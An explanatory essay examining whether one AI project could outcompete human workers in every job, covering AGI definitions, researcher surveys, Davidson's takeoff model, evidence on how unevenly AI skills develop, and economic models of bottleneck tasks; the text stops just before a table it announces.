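# Can one AI project outcompete people in every job? The capability threshold, the cooperation it needs, and the effect of close rivals

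## What the threshold claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike earlier systems that could only play chess or only translate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that many of the largest AI organisations aim to build AGI within the next decade.

People have long disputed how an advanced AI system would affect the economy. Some argue that above a certain level of general ability, the general-capability threshold, one AI system can quickly do any human job at higher quality and lower cost. They also argue that the first project to cross this threshold could take over much of the economy. A "project" here is a company, laboratory or state programme that develops and controls an advanced AI system.

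Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, about half of which pays for human labour. The inventor of a better machine normally collects only a small part of that money, because buyers still need people for everything the machine can't do. A project past the threshold would sell a substitute for all human labour.

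### The four conditions

The threshold bundles four conditions together, and a system could meet three of them and still leave most people at their desks.

Generality means that the system can do any job. It matters just as much to the claim that one project has this ability. If a thousand firms each built a specialised machine, and together the machines covered every job, workers would face the same competition, but no single project would hold the advantage.

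Quality means work at least as good as a person's, but this doesn't specify which person. People differ enormously at any kind of mental work, and an AI may be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at something else. For that reason *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, rejects the idea of a single human level. An employer compares the AI only with whoever would otherwise fill the post, who may be an average clerk or a very good surgeon.

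The cost condition is that the finished work comes out cheaper, counting failed attempts and the hours that someone spends checking.

The speed condition concerns how soon customers can put the system to work in a new job, not how fast it generates text. They must be able to do this within months of the system's completion, including the time it takes to connect it to a hospital's records or teach it a firm's procedures. If each industry needs five years for this setup, rivals have five years to catch up.

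All four conditions are about jobs, but most measurements of AI are about tasks. A task is one unit of work, such as drafting a discharge letter. A job is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that an employer pays a person for. A ward nurse may draft the letter, but she also notices that the patient can't read it, is responsible for the dose, and knows which doctor to call at night. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argues that even a fifth of a job is hard to automate, because the tasks are intertwined and firms organize the work around one person who has the full context. Firms can reorganize the work to suit a machine, but he says this typically takes decades.

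### Definitions that set the bar in terms of work

Several well-known definitions of advanced AI describe the work a system can do, which makes them easy to hold against the four conditions.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This falls well short of outperforming humans at all such work, and the definition sets no limit on cost. A system that beat people at 60% of valuable work but cost ten times their wages would qualify. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a new set of principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, as less about future AGI and more about the present.

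AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses a stricter standard. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked most of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That wording comes from the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", which applies the same test to occupations instead of tasks.

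Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. That is sensible for a survey about technology, but it leaves out something that matters to the threshold claim, since a patient who insists on a human therapist is a paying customer the AI project doesn't get.

Respondents put even odds of full automation of labor about 70 years later than even odds of high-level machine intelligence, although machines that can do every task would seem able to do every job. The gap was still 56 years in the group's latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause. It may be that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, or that only the question about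 occupations came after a warm-up in which people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time. Some respondents may also have pictured actual adoption, against the instructions. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, so the gap is poor evidence about when anything will happen, but it is decent evidence that even specialists think of different things when asked about "every task" and "every job".

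Davidson defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish within one year if they made it a priority. "Cognitive" tasks include whatever someone could in principle do remotely, plus whatever the brain does in a physical job, such as a plumber's judgement about what he sees under the sink, but not turning the wrench. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which requires enough computing capacity to run a copy of the AI for every person who now does the task.

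| Definition | Generality | Quality | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Absent | Absent |
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Every task, minus human-only aspects | Better than human workers | Cheaper | Absent |
| Full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, minus human-only aspects | Better than human workers | Cheaper | Absent |
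| AGI, Davidson | Roughly all cognitive tasks | As good as a human professional | Partly: the switch must be profitable | Within one year |

Other versions set the threshold higher or lower. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a threshold of over 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them. *Keep the Future Human* defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that no living person meets.

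Only the definition of "full" AGI requires a single system. The 2019 survey's definition refers to machines "collectively", and Davidson's allows for many AIs working together. So the world could reach high-level machine intelligence, in the surveys' sense, without any one project crossing the threshold.

### Ability and use

The survey instructions read "Think feasibility, not adoption". Arguments about AI and jobs often confuse feasibility, which is what a system can do, with adoption, which also depends on contracts, laws, habits and trust.

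Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". He guesses that about three years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Going from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% would take more like ten years, assuming the AI does what its makers intend. He expects this to be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block them, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions. He holds this view weakly, since a laboratory might keep its best system in-house to do AI research and then release it everywhere at once, or a superhuman system might persuade regulators to allow its use.

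The Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions* calls a similar delay the "diffusion gap", meaning the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. The essay gives a 50% chance that this gap will be less than ten years and a 25% chance that it will be less than three.

These are personal estimates, and Davidson says his own probabilities are not robust. The available data concern much weaker systems. Broady, Dunson and a co-author (2026) find in a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper that an occupation's exposure to AI does not automatically lead to job losses, at least in the short run. They interpret exposure as a sign that an occupation is being reorganised. This is a good reason not to predict unemployment from a table of tasks, but it doesn't show what employers would do with a system they could use without reorganising work around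 it.

### Advantage and rent

To work out whether anyone would still hire people if a system beat them at everything, economists usually start by distinguishing absolute advantage from comparative advantage. Someone has an absolute advantage at a task if they can do it with fewer resources than someone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less other output to do it than someone else would.

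Suppose Ana and Ben run a small office. In a day, Ana can draft four contracts or send eight invoices, while Ben can draft one contract or send four invoices. Ana has the absolute advantage at both tasks, but Ben's work is still useful. To send an invoice, Ana gives up half a contract and Ben gives up only a quarter, so Ben has the comparative advantage at invoices. If each of them divides the day evenly between the two tasks, the office produces 2.5 contracts and 6 invoices. If Ben sends only invoices and Ana spends three-quarters of her day on contracts and the rest on invoices, the office produces 3 contracts and the same 6 invoices.

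The example still works if Ana is an AI, so being better at every task doesn't by itself push people out of work. But it depends on Ana having only one day. If the office could copy her for the price of some electricity, it wouldn't have to delay contracts while she sent invoices, and Ben would keep his job only by working for less than a copy costs. He would still have a comparative advantage in something useful, but it might not earn him a wage he could live on. Much of the disagreement over cost is therefore about how scarce compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI, will be.

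The second half of the claim, about one project taking over, depends on rent, which is profit above the level that competition would leave. If a firm pays $50 for a piece of work that the system can do for $5, a project without rivals can charge $45 and the firm still saves money. Once a second project offers an equally good system, each undercuts the other until the price nears $5. The system still does the work for $45 less than the firm used to pay, but nearly all of that saving now goes to customers. Genewein and colleagues think this is very likely for the mental work that today's AIs can do, which they expect to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where only the best system is good enough.

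The project can collect rent for long only if chipmakers, staff and customers keep dealing with it, governments don't block it, and no near-miss competitor is close behind. Its system can't guarantee any of these conditions. A near-miss competitor is a project whose system falls just short of the threshold when another project crosses it. OpenAI planned for a close finish in its Charter, pledging to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

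### Sudden progress and the intelligence explosion

The gap between the leader and the runner-up depends partly on how fast AI improves near the threshold, which researchers have long debated. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, asked whether advanced AI would let some small group take over the world. She thought this could happen without a step change in anything, but that a step change would make it more likely.

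AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a step change, which it calls a discontinuity, as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. The group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies. It found no convincing reason to expect a discontinuity from AGI, even after considering the idea that overtaking humans is a special point.

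A steadily improving system can reach the point at which hiring it is profitable without a sudden jump in the technology. Steady progress can also be fast. Davidson assumes progress without sudden kinks, but still gives about a 15% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that this will take less than five years. At that pace, a rival six months behind could have a much worse product.

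People often confuse the threshold with an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research again. The term comes from the computer scientist I. J. Good. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes him as writing in 1964 that after the first smarter-than-human machine "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Genewein and colleagues explain that the loop could produce faster than exponential growth because the growth rate, which is constant in exponential growth, could rise as AI becomes more capable. In theory, such growth reaches infinity in finite time, but in practice some friction usually bends the curve into an S well before then.

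An explosion could start far below the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated but other sectors are only 5% automated. Growth still becomes explosive within six years, even though people do most of the work outside software research. AI could also reach the threshold without an explosion, if a system could do every job but research on its successor got harder faster than the system could speed it up. An explosion would matter to the takeover argument mainly because it could extend the first project's lead.

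### The chain of steps

The whole argument is a chain, and its early links can hold while a later one breaks. A project could satisfy all four conditions and still end up as an ordinary supplier, if a very rich one. For the takeover to happen, all of the following have to be true:

1. There is a level of ability at which one system can do every job, instead of a long series of levels at which AI takes over one kind of work after another.
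2. No bottleneck task remains with people, that is, no task that limits the output of the whole process however fast the other tasks go.
3. The system costs less than a person for the same accepted work, and there is enough compute to run it in a large share of the world's jobs.
4. Some project actually builds a system that good, which depends on how far the systems of 2026 still have to go.
5. That project finds a way to turn its lead into income and control over assets.
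6. Workers, suppliers, customers and investors keep cooperating with it.
7. Governments neither block the project nor set terms that take most of the gain away.
8. No near-miss competitor catches up before the project has secured its position.

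## Whether ability to do jobs arrives all at once

So far machines have taken over human work piece by piece. They could add up a column of figures long before they could translate a letter. For the threshold claim to be true, this pattern has to end. At some level of general ability, one system must become able, at about the same time, to do all the jobs that still need people.

People who expect AI to gain the ability to do every job all at once usually cite how humans evolved, the idea that intelligence rests on one simple method, or the fact that humans do nearly every job in the economy.

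### The argument from apes

A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but the two look very similar inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They point out that humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why we can go to the moon and chimpanzees can't. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, and that was enough to open a huge gap in ability. If AI is similar, a model that is no use as an engineer, a lawyer or a manager might have a successor only a few times larger that is good at all three.

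Yudkowsky and Soares compare a sudden jump in AI ability to nuclear fission, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and the atoms release more neutrons. If every 100 neutrons lead to 99 new ones, a burst of 1,000 neutrons dies out within 1,000 generations. If they lead to 101, the same burst grows to about 21 million. A little more uranium is enough to cause this change. They think AI will probably cross a similar threshold, but that nobody knows where it is. In humans, the trigger may have been language, abstract thought, or a mix of abilities that each had to be good enough. Today's AIs may lack just one piece, such as long-term memory.

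This makes the argument hard to test, because any record of smooth progress is compatible with a threshold just ahead. The comparison with fission also fits an intelligence explosion better than it fits jobs, because learning to do a nurse's job doesn't make a system better at a lawyer's. Yudkowsky and Soares's own conclusion requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, with or without a threshold. They treat thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

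AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for surviving and getting along in a group, not for the things people are unusually good at. At surviving and getting along, humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. If someone had bred chimpanzees for engineering, they might have produced steadily better engineers with no sudden gap. AI companies are like that breeder, since they train their systems for work that customers pay for. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a whole group share each invention.

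Davidson tried to repair the argument with a thought experiment, which Astral Codex Ten retells. Suppose evolution had been selecting for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons, then by accident produced humans, who run slowly but go on to invent cars and rockets. Humans would then have leapt ahead even at the trait evolution was selecting for. Davidson said this made him only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden leap in AI, because nobody has observed such a case, and even a real one would be a single example.

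### A single method

If intelligence is simple, someone might discover how to build it in one step, and the ability to do every job might come with it. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect this. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. The kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be enough, given more hardware and some adjustment.

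AI Impacts considers the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and very few of them caused a jump. A method that hasn't been discovered yet could produce a sudden leap. But if deep learning is the method, the leap in understanding has already happened, and what remains is mostly accumulating hardware, which usually happens gradually.

The same models are now tested on science, coding and office work, which makes it more plausible that one method can cover every kind of mental work. But that method could still produce some abilities years before others, just as a student can learn both arithmetic and calculus by doing exercises and master arithmetic ten years before calculus.

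### Passing people

People do nearly all the work in the economy, so a small improvement that takes AI past them could raise its value enormously, even if the technology has improved no faster than before. AI Impacts calls this argument the human-competition threshold. For example, nobody would buy a machine bookkeeper that was slightly worse value than a person, but everybody would buy a successor that was slightly better value. The argument doesn't require any special level of intelligence to exist in nature.

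AI Impacts argues that people differ too much in skill for AI to surpass all of them at once. An AI would outperform careless bookkeepers first and excellent ones much later. How it compares with any one bookkeeper would also vary by task. It might reconcile accounts better than she does but be worse at working out why a client has stopped paying.

The history of AI gives some idea of how wide the range of human ability is. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that machines took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating every human player. The same progress took more than 30 years in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In the video game StarCraft, machines took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts. But *Time for AI to cross the human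 performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that machines took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at sorting photographs into categories.

These figures support AI Impacts on both points, but years are a poor measure of how wide the human range is, since a faster-improving AI would cross the same range sooner. The range from beginner to world champion is also wider than the range of people an employer would consider for a job. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some mental ability that matters everywhere.

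AI Impacts also discusses uneven skills. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in all circumstances, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first system that could do every job would probably have been much better than people at most kinds of work for some time. It would cross the threshold once its last few weaknesses were fixed, and by then its owner might have been selling its other abilities for years.

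### How far apart tasks are in difficulty

People who agree that AI will improve smoothly could still disagree about whether it will become able to do jobs all at once. The answer depends on how much AI has to improve to get from the easy tasks to the hard ones, and how fast it is improving at the time.

A simple model shows how much the speed of AI progress matters. If the ability that tasks require follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and AI can do every task below its own level of ability, then it has to improve by about 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of the curve's spread) to go from 20% of tasks to 99%. This takes about 0.8 years if AI improves by one standard deviation every three months, and about 6.3 years if each standard deviation takes two years.

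| Time to improve by one standard deviation | From 20% to 50% of tasks | From 20% to 99% of tasks | Change during the year around the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 0.2 years | 0.8 years | From 2% to 98% |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 3.2 years | From 31% to 69% |
| 2 years | 1.7 years | 6.3 years | From 40% to 60% |

In the top row, nearly everyone's work comes within reach of AI in a single year, although the model has no sudden jumps. In the bottom row, AI takes a whole year to get through the middle fifth of tasks. The example stops at 99% because a bell curve has no upper end, so AI never reaches every task in this model. Getting from 99% to 99.9% takes another 0.8 standard deviations.

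If each job consisted of 20 tasks picked at random, AI would become able to do whole jobs later than individual tasks, but over a shorter period. It could do a whole job only once it could do the hardest of the 20 tasks, so when it could do 92% of all tasks, it could do only about 20% of jobs. It would reach 99% of jobs when it could do 99.95% of tasks. These two points are only about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which would take 3.7 years in the slow case, compared with 6.3 years for individual tasks. But the tasks in real jobs aren't random. A lawyer's tasks resemble one another more than they resemble a chef's, which would spread out the times at which AI could do different jobs.

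Davidson gives reasons to expect either a narrow or a wide spread. In support of a narrow one, he suggests that chimpanzees, however well trained, might not be able to do even 20% of the mental tasks in the economy. If a human brain, at three times the size, is enough to do 100% of them, a model three times as large might be enough to make the same jump, and training it would take only about ten times as much computing.

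AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others. It learns most easily when it has plenty of examples, when answers are easier to check than to produce, and when mistakes do little harm. Davidson thinks that people may have automated more than 80% of the mental tasks of 1700, when most people worked in farming, by methods that did not come close to automating the rest. He notes that the comparison with chimpanzees ignores this possibility because it assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale.

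### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy turned these guesses into a forecast of the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate them all. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could reach it, and 50% because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

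The model measures distance in effective compute, which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the software. If new software gets the same result from half the computing, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that training the 100% system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

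His evidence for these numbers was loose. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the difference in brain size between more and less able people suggests a factor below ten. But GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and that improvement seemed smaller than going from 20% of jobs to 100%, which suggests a factor above a hundred.

Davidson then estimated how long developers would take to increase effective compute by a factor of 10,000. Effective compute grows as software improves, computing gets cheaper, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. In a simple version of the model, it grows about threefold a year, so the increase takes about eight years. Modeling investment more carefully raised the estimate to twelve years. The estimate fell to about five years when Davidson included AI's help with AI research and the wider economy, while allowing for the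 tasks AI couldn't do to slow down the rest.

Davidson also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The median was lower than his best-guess run partly because in some runs AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Three years roughly matches the middle row of the table above, and his range includes the other two rows.

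Several inputs to Davidson's model soon looked too cautious. Davidson guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI and start pouring in money around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already described that date as far too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, says that Davidson's model and the earlier forecast he built it on both projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 as its date for AGI instead of 2043.

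Part of the difference comes from software. Davidson assumed that better algorithms double what developers get from each unit of computing about once a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three later estimates of this doubling time, all between six and eight months.

At 10.7-fold growth a year, AI would cross the 10,000-fold gap in just under four years even if it gave no help with research, about half the time it takes in Davidson's simple version. But nobody has yet been able to check the figure of 10,000, so we know that AI is advancing faster than he expected but not how far it has to go. The model also ranks every AI on a single scale of effective compute, which assumes that more of it makes a system better at everything, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

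### How uneven AI skills are

Test results suggest that a single scale describes current systems fairly well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model versions on twelve tests, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step computer tasks. One general factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation the tests share. The work tests didn't form a separate group, and a model's average on the other tests largely predicted its score on each work test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Its data come from the same public leaderboard as Zhu's, so the support is only partly independent.

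This pattern exists partly because newer models are better at everything. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the general factor's share fell to 59.6%, although there is too little data to be sure how much of that fall is real. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor is breaking up. He found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But the second figure comes from just four models, and Krakauer calls his statistical conclusions provisional. Zhu's sample is better evidence because it is larger and more recent, and it still has one dominant factor.

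But tasks can become possible at different times even when there is a strong general factor. The children who are best at arithmetic are usually also the best at calculus, but they all learn arithmetic years earlier. Zhu's method can't detect this gap because it first rescales every test to the same average and spread, which removes any difference in difficulty between the tests.

To measure the spread, we need to know how often AI succeeds at many different tasks and how quickly that changes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. An answer succeeded if the grader thought a manager would accept it without edits.

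They describe two ways automation could proceed. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow band of tasks to nearly always succeeding, then moves on to the next band. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at all tasks together. The threshold claim depends on a third possibility, a crashing wave wide enough to cover the whole economy.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI is improving gradually across a broad range of work. Long tasks were only a little harder for AI than short ones, and success rates in different fields were surprisingly close, from 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only tasks with a substantial text component). On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models improved from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If success follows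 the S-shaped curve that the study fits to its data, and keeps rising at that pace, going from 20% to 99% takes about 17 years, much longer than in even the bottom row of the table.

At the same pace, the difference between law and maintenance is only a little over two years of progress. So most of the spread seems to be between tasks within an occupation, such as different parts of a lawyer's work, rather than between occupations. This fits the example of jobs made of 20 tasks, in which AI becomes able to do whole jobs late, but within a fairly short period.

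The 17-year figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Graders disagree and AI answers vary by chance, so some failures have nothing to do with how hard the task was, which makes the spread look wider than it is. But the researchers left out tasks on which AI seemed likely to save less than 10% of the worker's time, and they gave the AI all the information it needed in the prompt. Those choices probably removed many of the hardest tasks. The data also end in 2025, and faster progress since then would shorten the crossing. Mertens and colleagues think a slowdown is more likely, because the computing used in training can't keep growing at its recent rate.

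In software, progress looks more like a series of waves. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that success on its software and research tasks falls steeply as the tasks get longer. By METR's curve, a model that succeeds half the time at one length would succeed about 25% of the time on tasks ten times as long, compared with about 43% by the curve for the wider set of jobs. Mertens and colleagues suspect the difference arises because software tasks more often have a definite right answer. A programmer may see AI master one kind of task within months, while an office manager sees slow improvement across all tasks.

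The same study gives some evidence on the argument from apes, which suggests that a larger brain of the same design can greatly improve every ability. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better than smaller models on short tasks, but had only a modest advantage on long ones. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every length. In current AI, then, size alone hasn't produced the large improvement in every ability that some people see in human evolution.

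AI therefore seems more likely to become able to do different jobs over several years than over a few months, at least while it improves at roughly its recent pace. If AI research sped up tenfold, a five-year gap would shrink to six months, and AI would become able to do all the jobs at nearly the same time.

A high average score could hide tasks that AI still can't do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. An employer who wanted to replace a consultant would have to find those holes first.

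## Why the last tasks done by people matter so much

Automating the last 1% of work might add more to output than automating the first 99%, because a process can go no faster than the people who are still part of it. If so, an AI that improves smoothly could cause output to jump suddenly when it takes over the last few tasks. Economists have built several models of how these last tasks hold back the rest, and the models differ on how abruptly the gains would arrive.

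### The limit on speed

Suppose a firm needs 100 hours to design a product, with one step following another. If AI does a share s of that work instantly, people still need 100 × (1 − s) hours for the rest, so the firm finishes 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before. At 90% automation, people need 10 hours and the work goes 10 times as fast. At 99%, they need one hour and it goes 100 times as fast. Human work limits the speed until AI does every step.

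Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The last few percentage points of automation increase the speed-up far more than the early ones. Going from 50% to 51% automation raises the speed-up from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100.

In practice AI also takes some time. If it works 50 times as fast as people, automating 99% of the work makes the whole process about 34 times as fast, and automating all of the work makes it 50 times as fast. If AI works 10,000 times as fast, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up from about 99 times to 10,000 times. Automating the last tasks therefore adds a lot of speed only if AI is far faster than the people it replaces.

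The share s is measured in working hours, so it can be very different from the share of cases that AI handles. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take longer than average. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 90% of claims, but the other 10% used to take half of the staff's time. Then s is only 50%, and the staff can process claims twice as fast, not ten times as fast.

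### One failed step

Under the speed limit, each task is either done or not done, but work can also be done badly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-ring, a rubber seal that failed before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In his model, a product depends on many steps, and one failed step can ruin it no matter how well people did the others. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas applies the model to jobs. For example, a restaurant can't use a cook who gets only most of a recipe right.

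A small improvement in an AI's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI has the same chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting the whole job right is that number raised to the 20th power. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes the job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time.

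Fixing one weak step also helps more when the other steps are already good. If each of the 20 steps is 95% reliable, making one perfect raises the success rate from 36% to 38%. If the other 19 are each 99.9% reliable, the same fix raises it from 93% to 98%. These figures assume errors are independent and nobody catches them. A person who corrects the mistakes can make an unreliable AI useful much earlier.

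Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add to Kremer's model a worker who decides how to divide her time among tasks. The qualities of the tasks still multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

Suppose a consultant has nine hours to write a report, which needs research, analysis and writing. The quality of each part equals the number of hours she spends on it, and the value of the report is the three qualities multiplied together. If she spends three hours on each part, the report is worth 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does the research instead, with a quality of 2 rather than her 3, she can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other parts, and the report is worth 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5.

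Better machines can make it worthwhile to automate several tasks at once, even when automating only one isn't. Suppose machines reach a quality of 6 at all three tasks, and each machine costs 100 in the same units as the report's value. One machine raises that value from 27 to 121.5, a gain of 94.5, which is less than the machine's cost. Two machines raise it to 324, a gain of 297 for a cost of 200. A third would lower the value to 216, because it would replace the consultant at her one remaining task, which she does with a quality of 9 now that she can give it her whole day.

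In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even if machines improve smoothly, and workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they still do become more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task in a job, overstate how many people will lose their work.

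### Handing over a chain of tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people still do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She could ask an AI to find the data, analyse it and draft the report one step at a time, checking each result herself, or she could ask it for the finished report and check only that. When AI does several steps in a row with no check in between, the paper calls those steps a chain.

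In the model, the firm needs every step, and AI has some chance of getting each one right. The worker writes a request, checks the result and tries again until it is right. Checking a chain of steps takes as long as checking its last step, and running the AI adds no human time. The expected human time for a chain is therefore the time for one check divided by the chance that AI gets every step right.

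They give an example with three steps, in which the figures for time are in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's chance of success | Cheapest choice for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, about 4.4 |

If the firm minimizes human time on each step separately, the three steps take 35.4 units of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, they take 15.6. The whole chain succeeds 26% of the time, but checking each attempt takes only 4 units, so the roughly four attempts needed take less time than doing the first step by hand. The AI therefore does the second step too, even though a person could do it in half the time it would take to get that step alone from the AI.

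Chains also change how much a firm gains from better AI. In another example by Demirer and colleagues, one step is much harder for AI than the other, and doing both by hand takes 14 units of time. As AI quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the total falls to about 10.3 units. Above that level the firm chains the two steps, and the total falls to 4 units when AI quality reaches 1. The improvement from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves about 6.3 units, compared with about 3.7 from all the improvement before it.

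At 0.92, the firm abruptly starts to gain more from each further improvement in AI. Human time doesn't suddenly drop, because the two ways of organising the work take equally long at that point. A firm might see little benefit from several generations of AI, then a lot from the next one, without any jump in the technology.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on which tasks people already give to AI. Those tasks tend to come next to each other in the order of work, and people are more likely to use AI for a given kind of step when AI does the neighbouring steps. Most occupations have no record of the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers had a language model work it out. But they also found these clusters in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The evidence fits the model of chains, but it comes from an early stage of adoption and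 can't show how long chains will become.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study how weak links, tasks that hold back the rest, affect an entire economy. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like one steering wheel for each car. At one or above, no task is essential, because enough of the others can replace it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for most of their calculations, so every task is essential but the economy can manage with somewhat less of the scarce ones.

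If machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 − s), the same formula as the limit on speed.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even an infinite supply would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then consider all the mental work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. An unlimited supply of that work would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than triple its level at 0.75. The conclusion that AI would have modest effects therefore depends heavily on the elasticity being well below one.

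The calculation also assumes that workers replaced by AI don't move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users assume either that workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which is the default, or that none of them move. The table shows how much this matters at an elasticity of 0.3, assuming people previously did all the automated work and are equally good at the remaining tasks.

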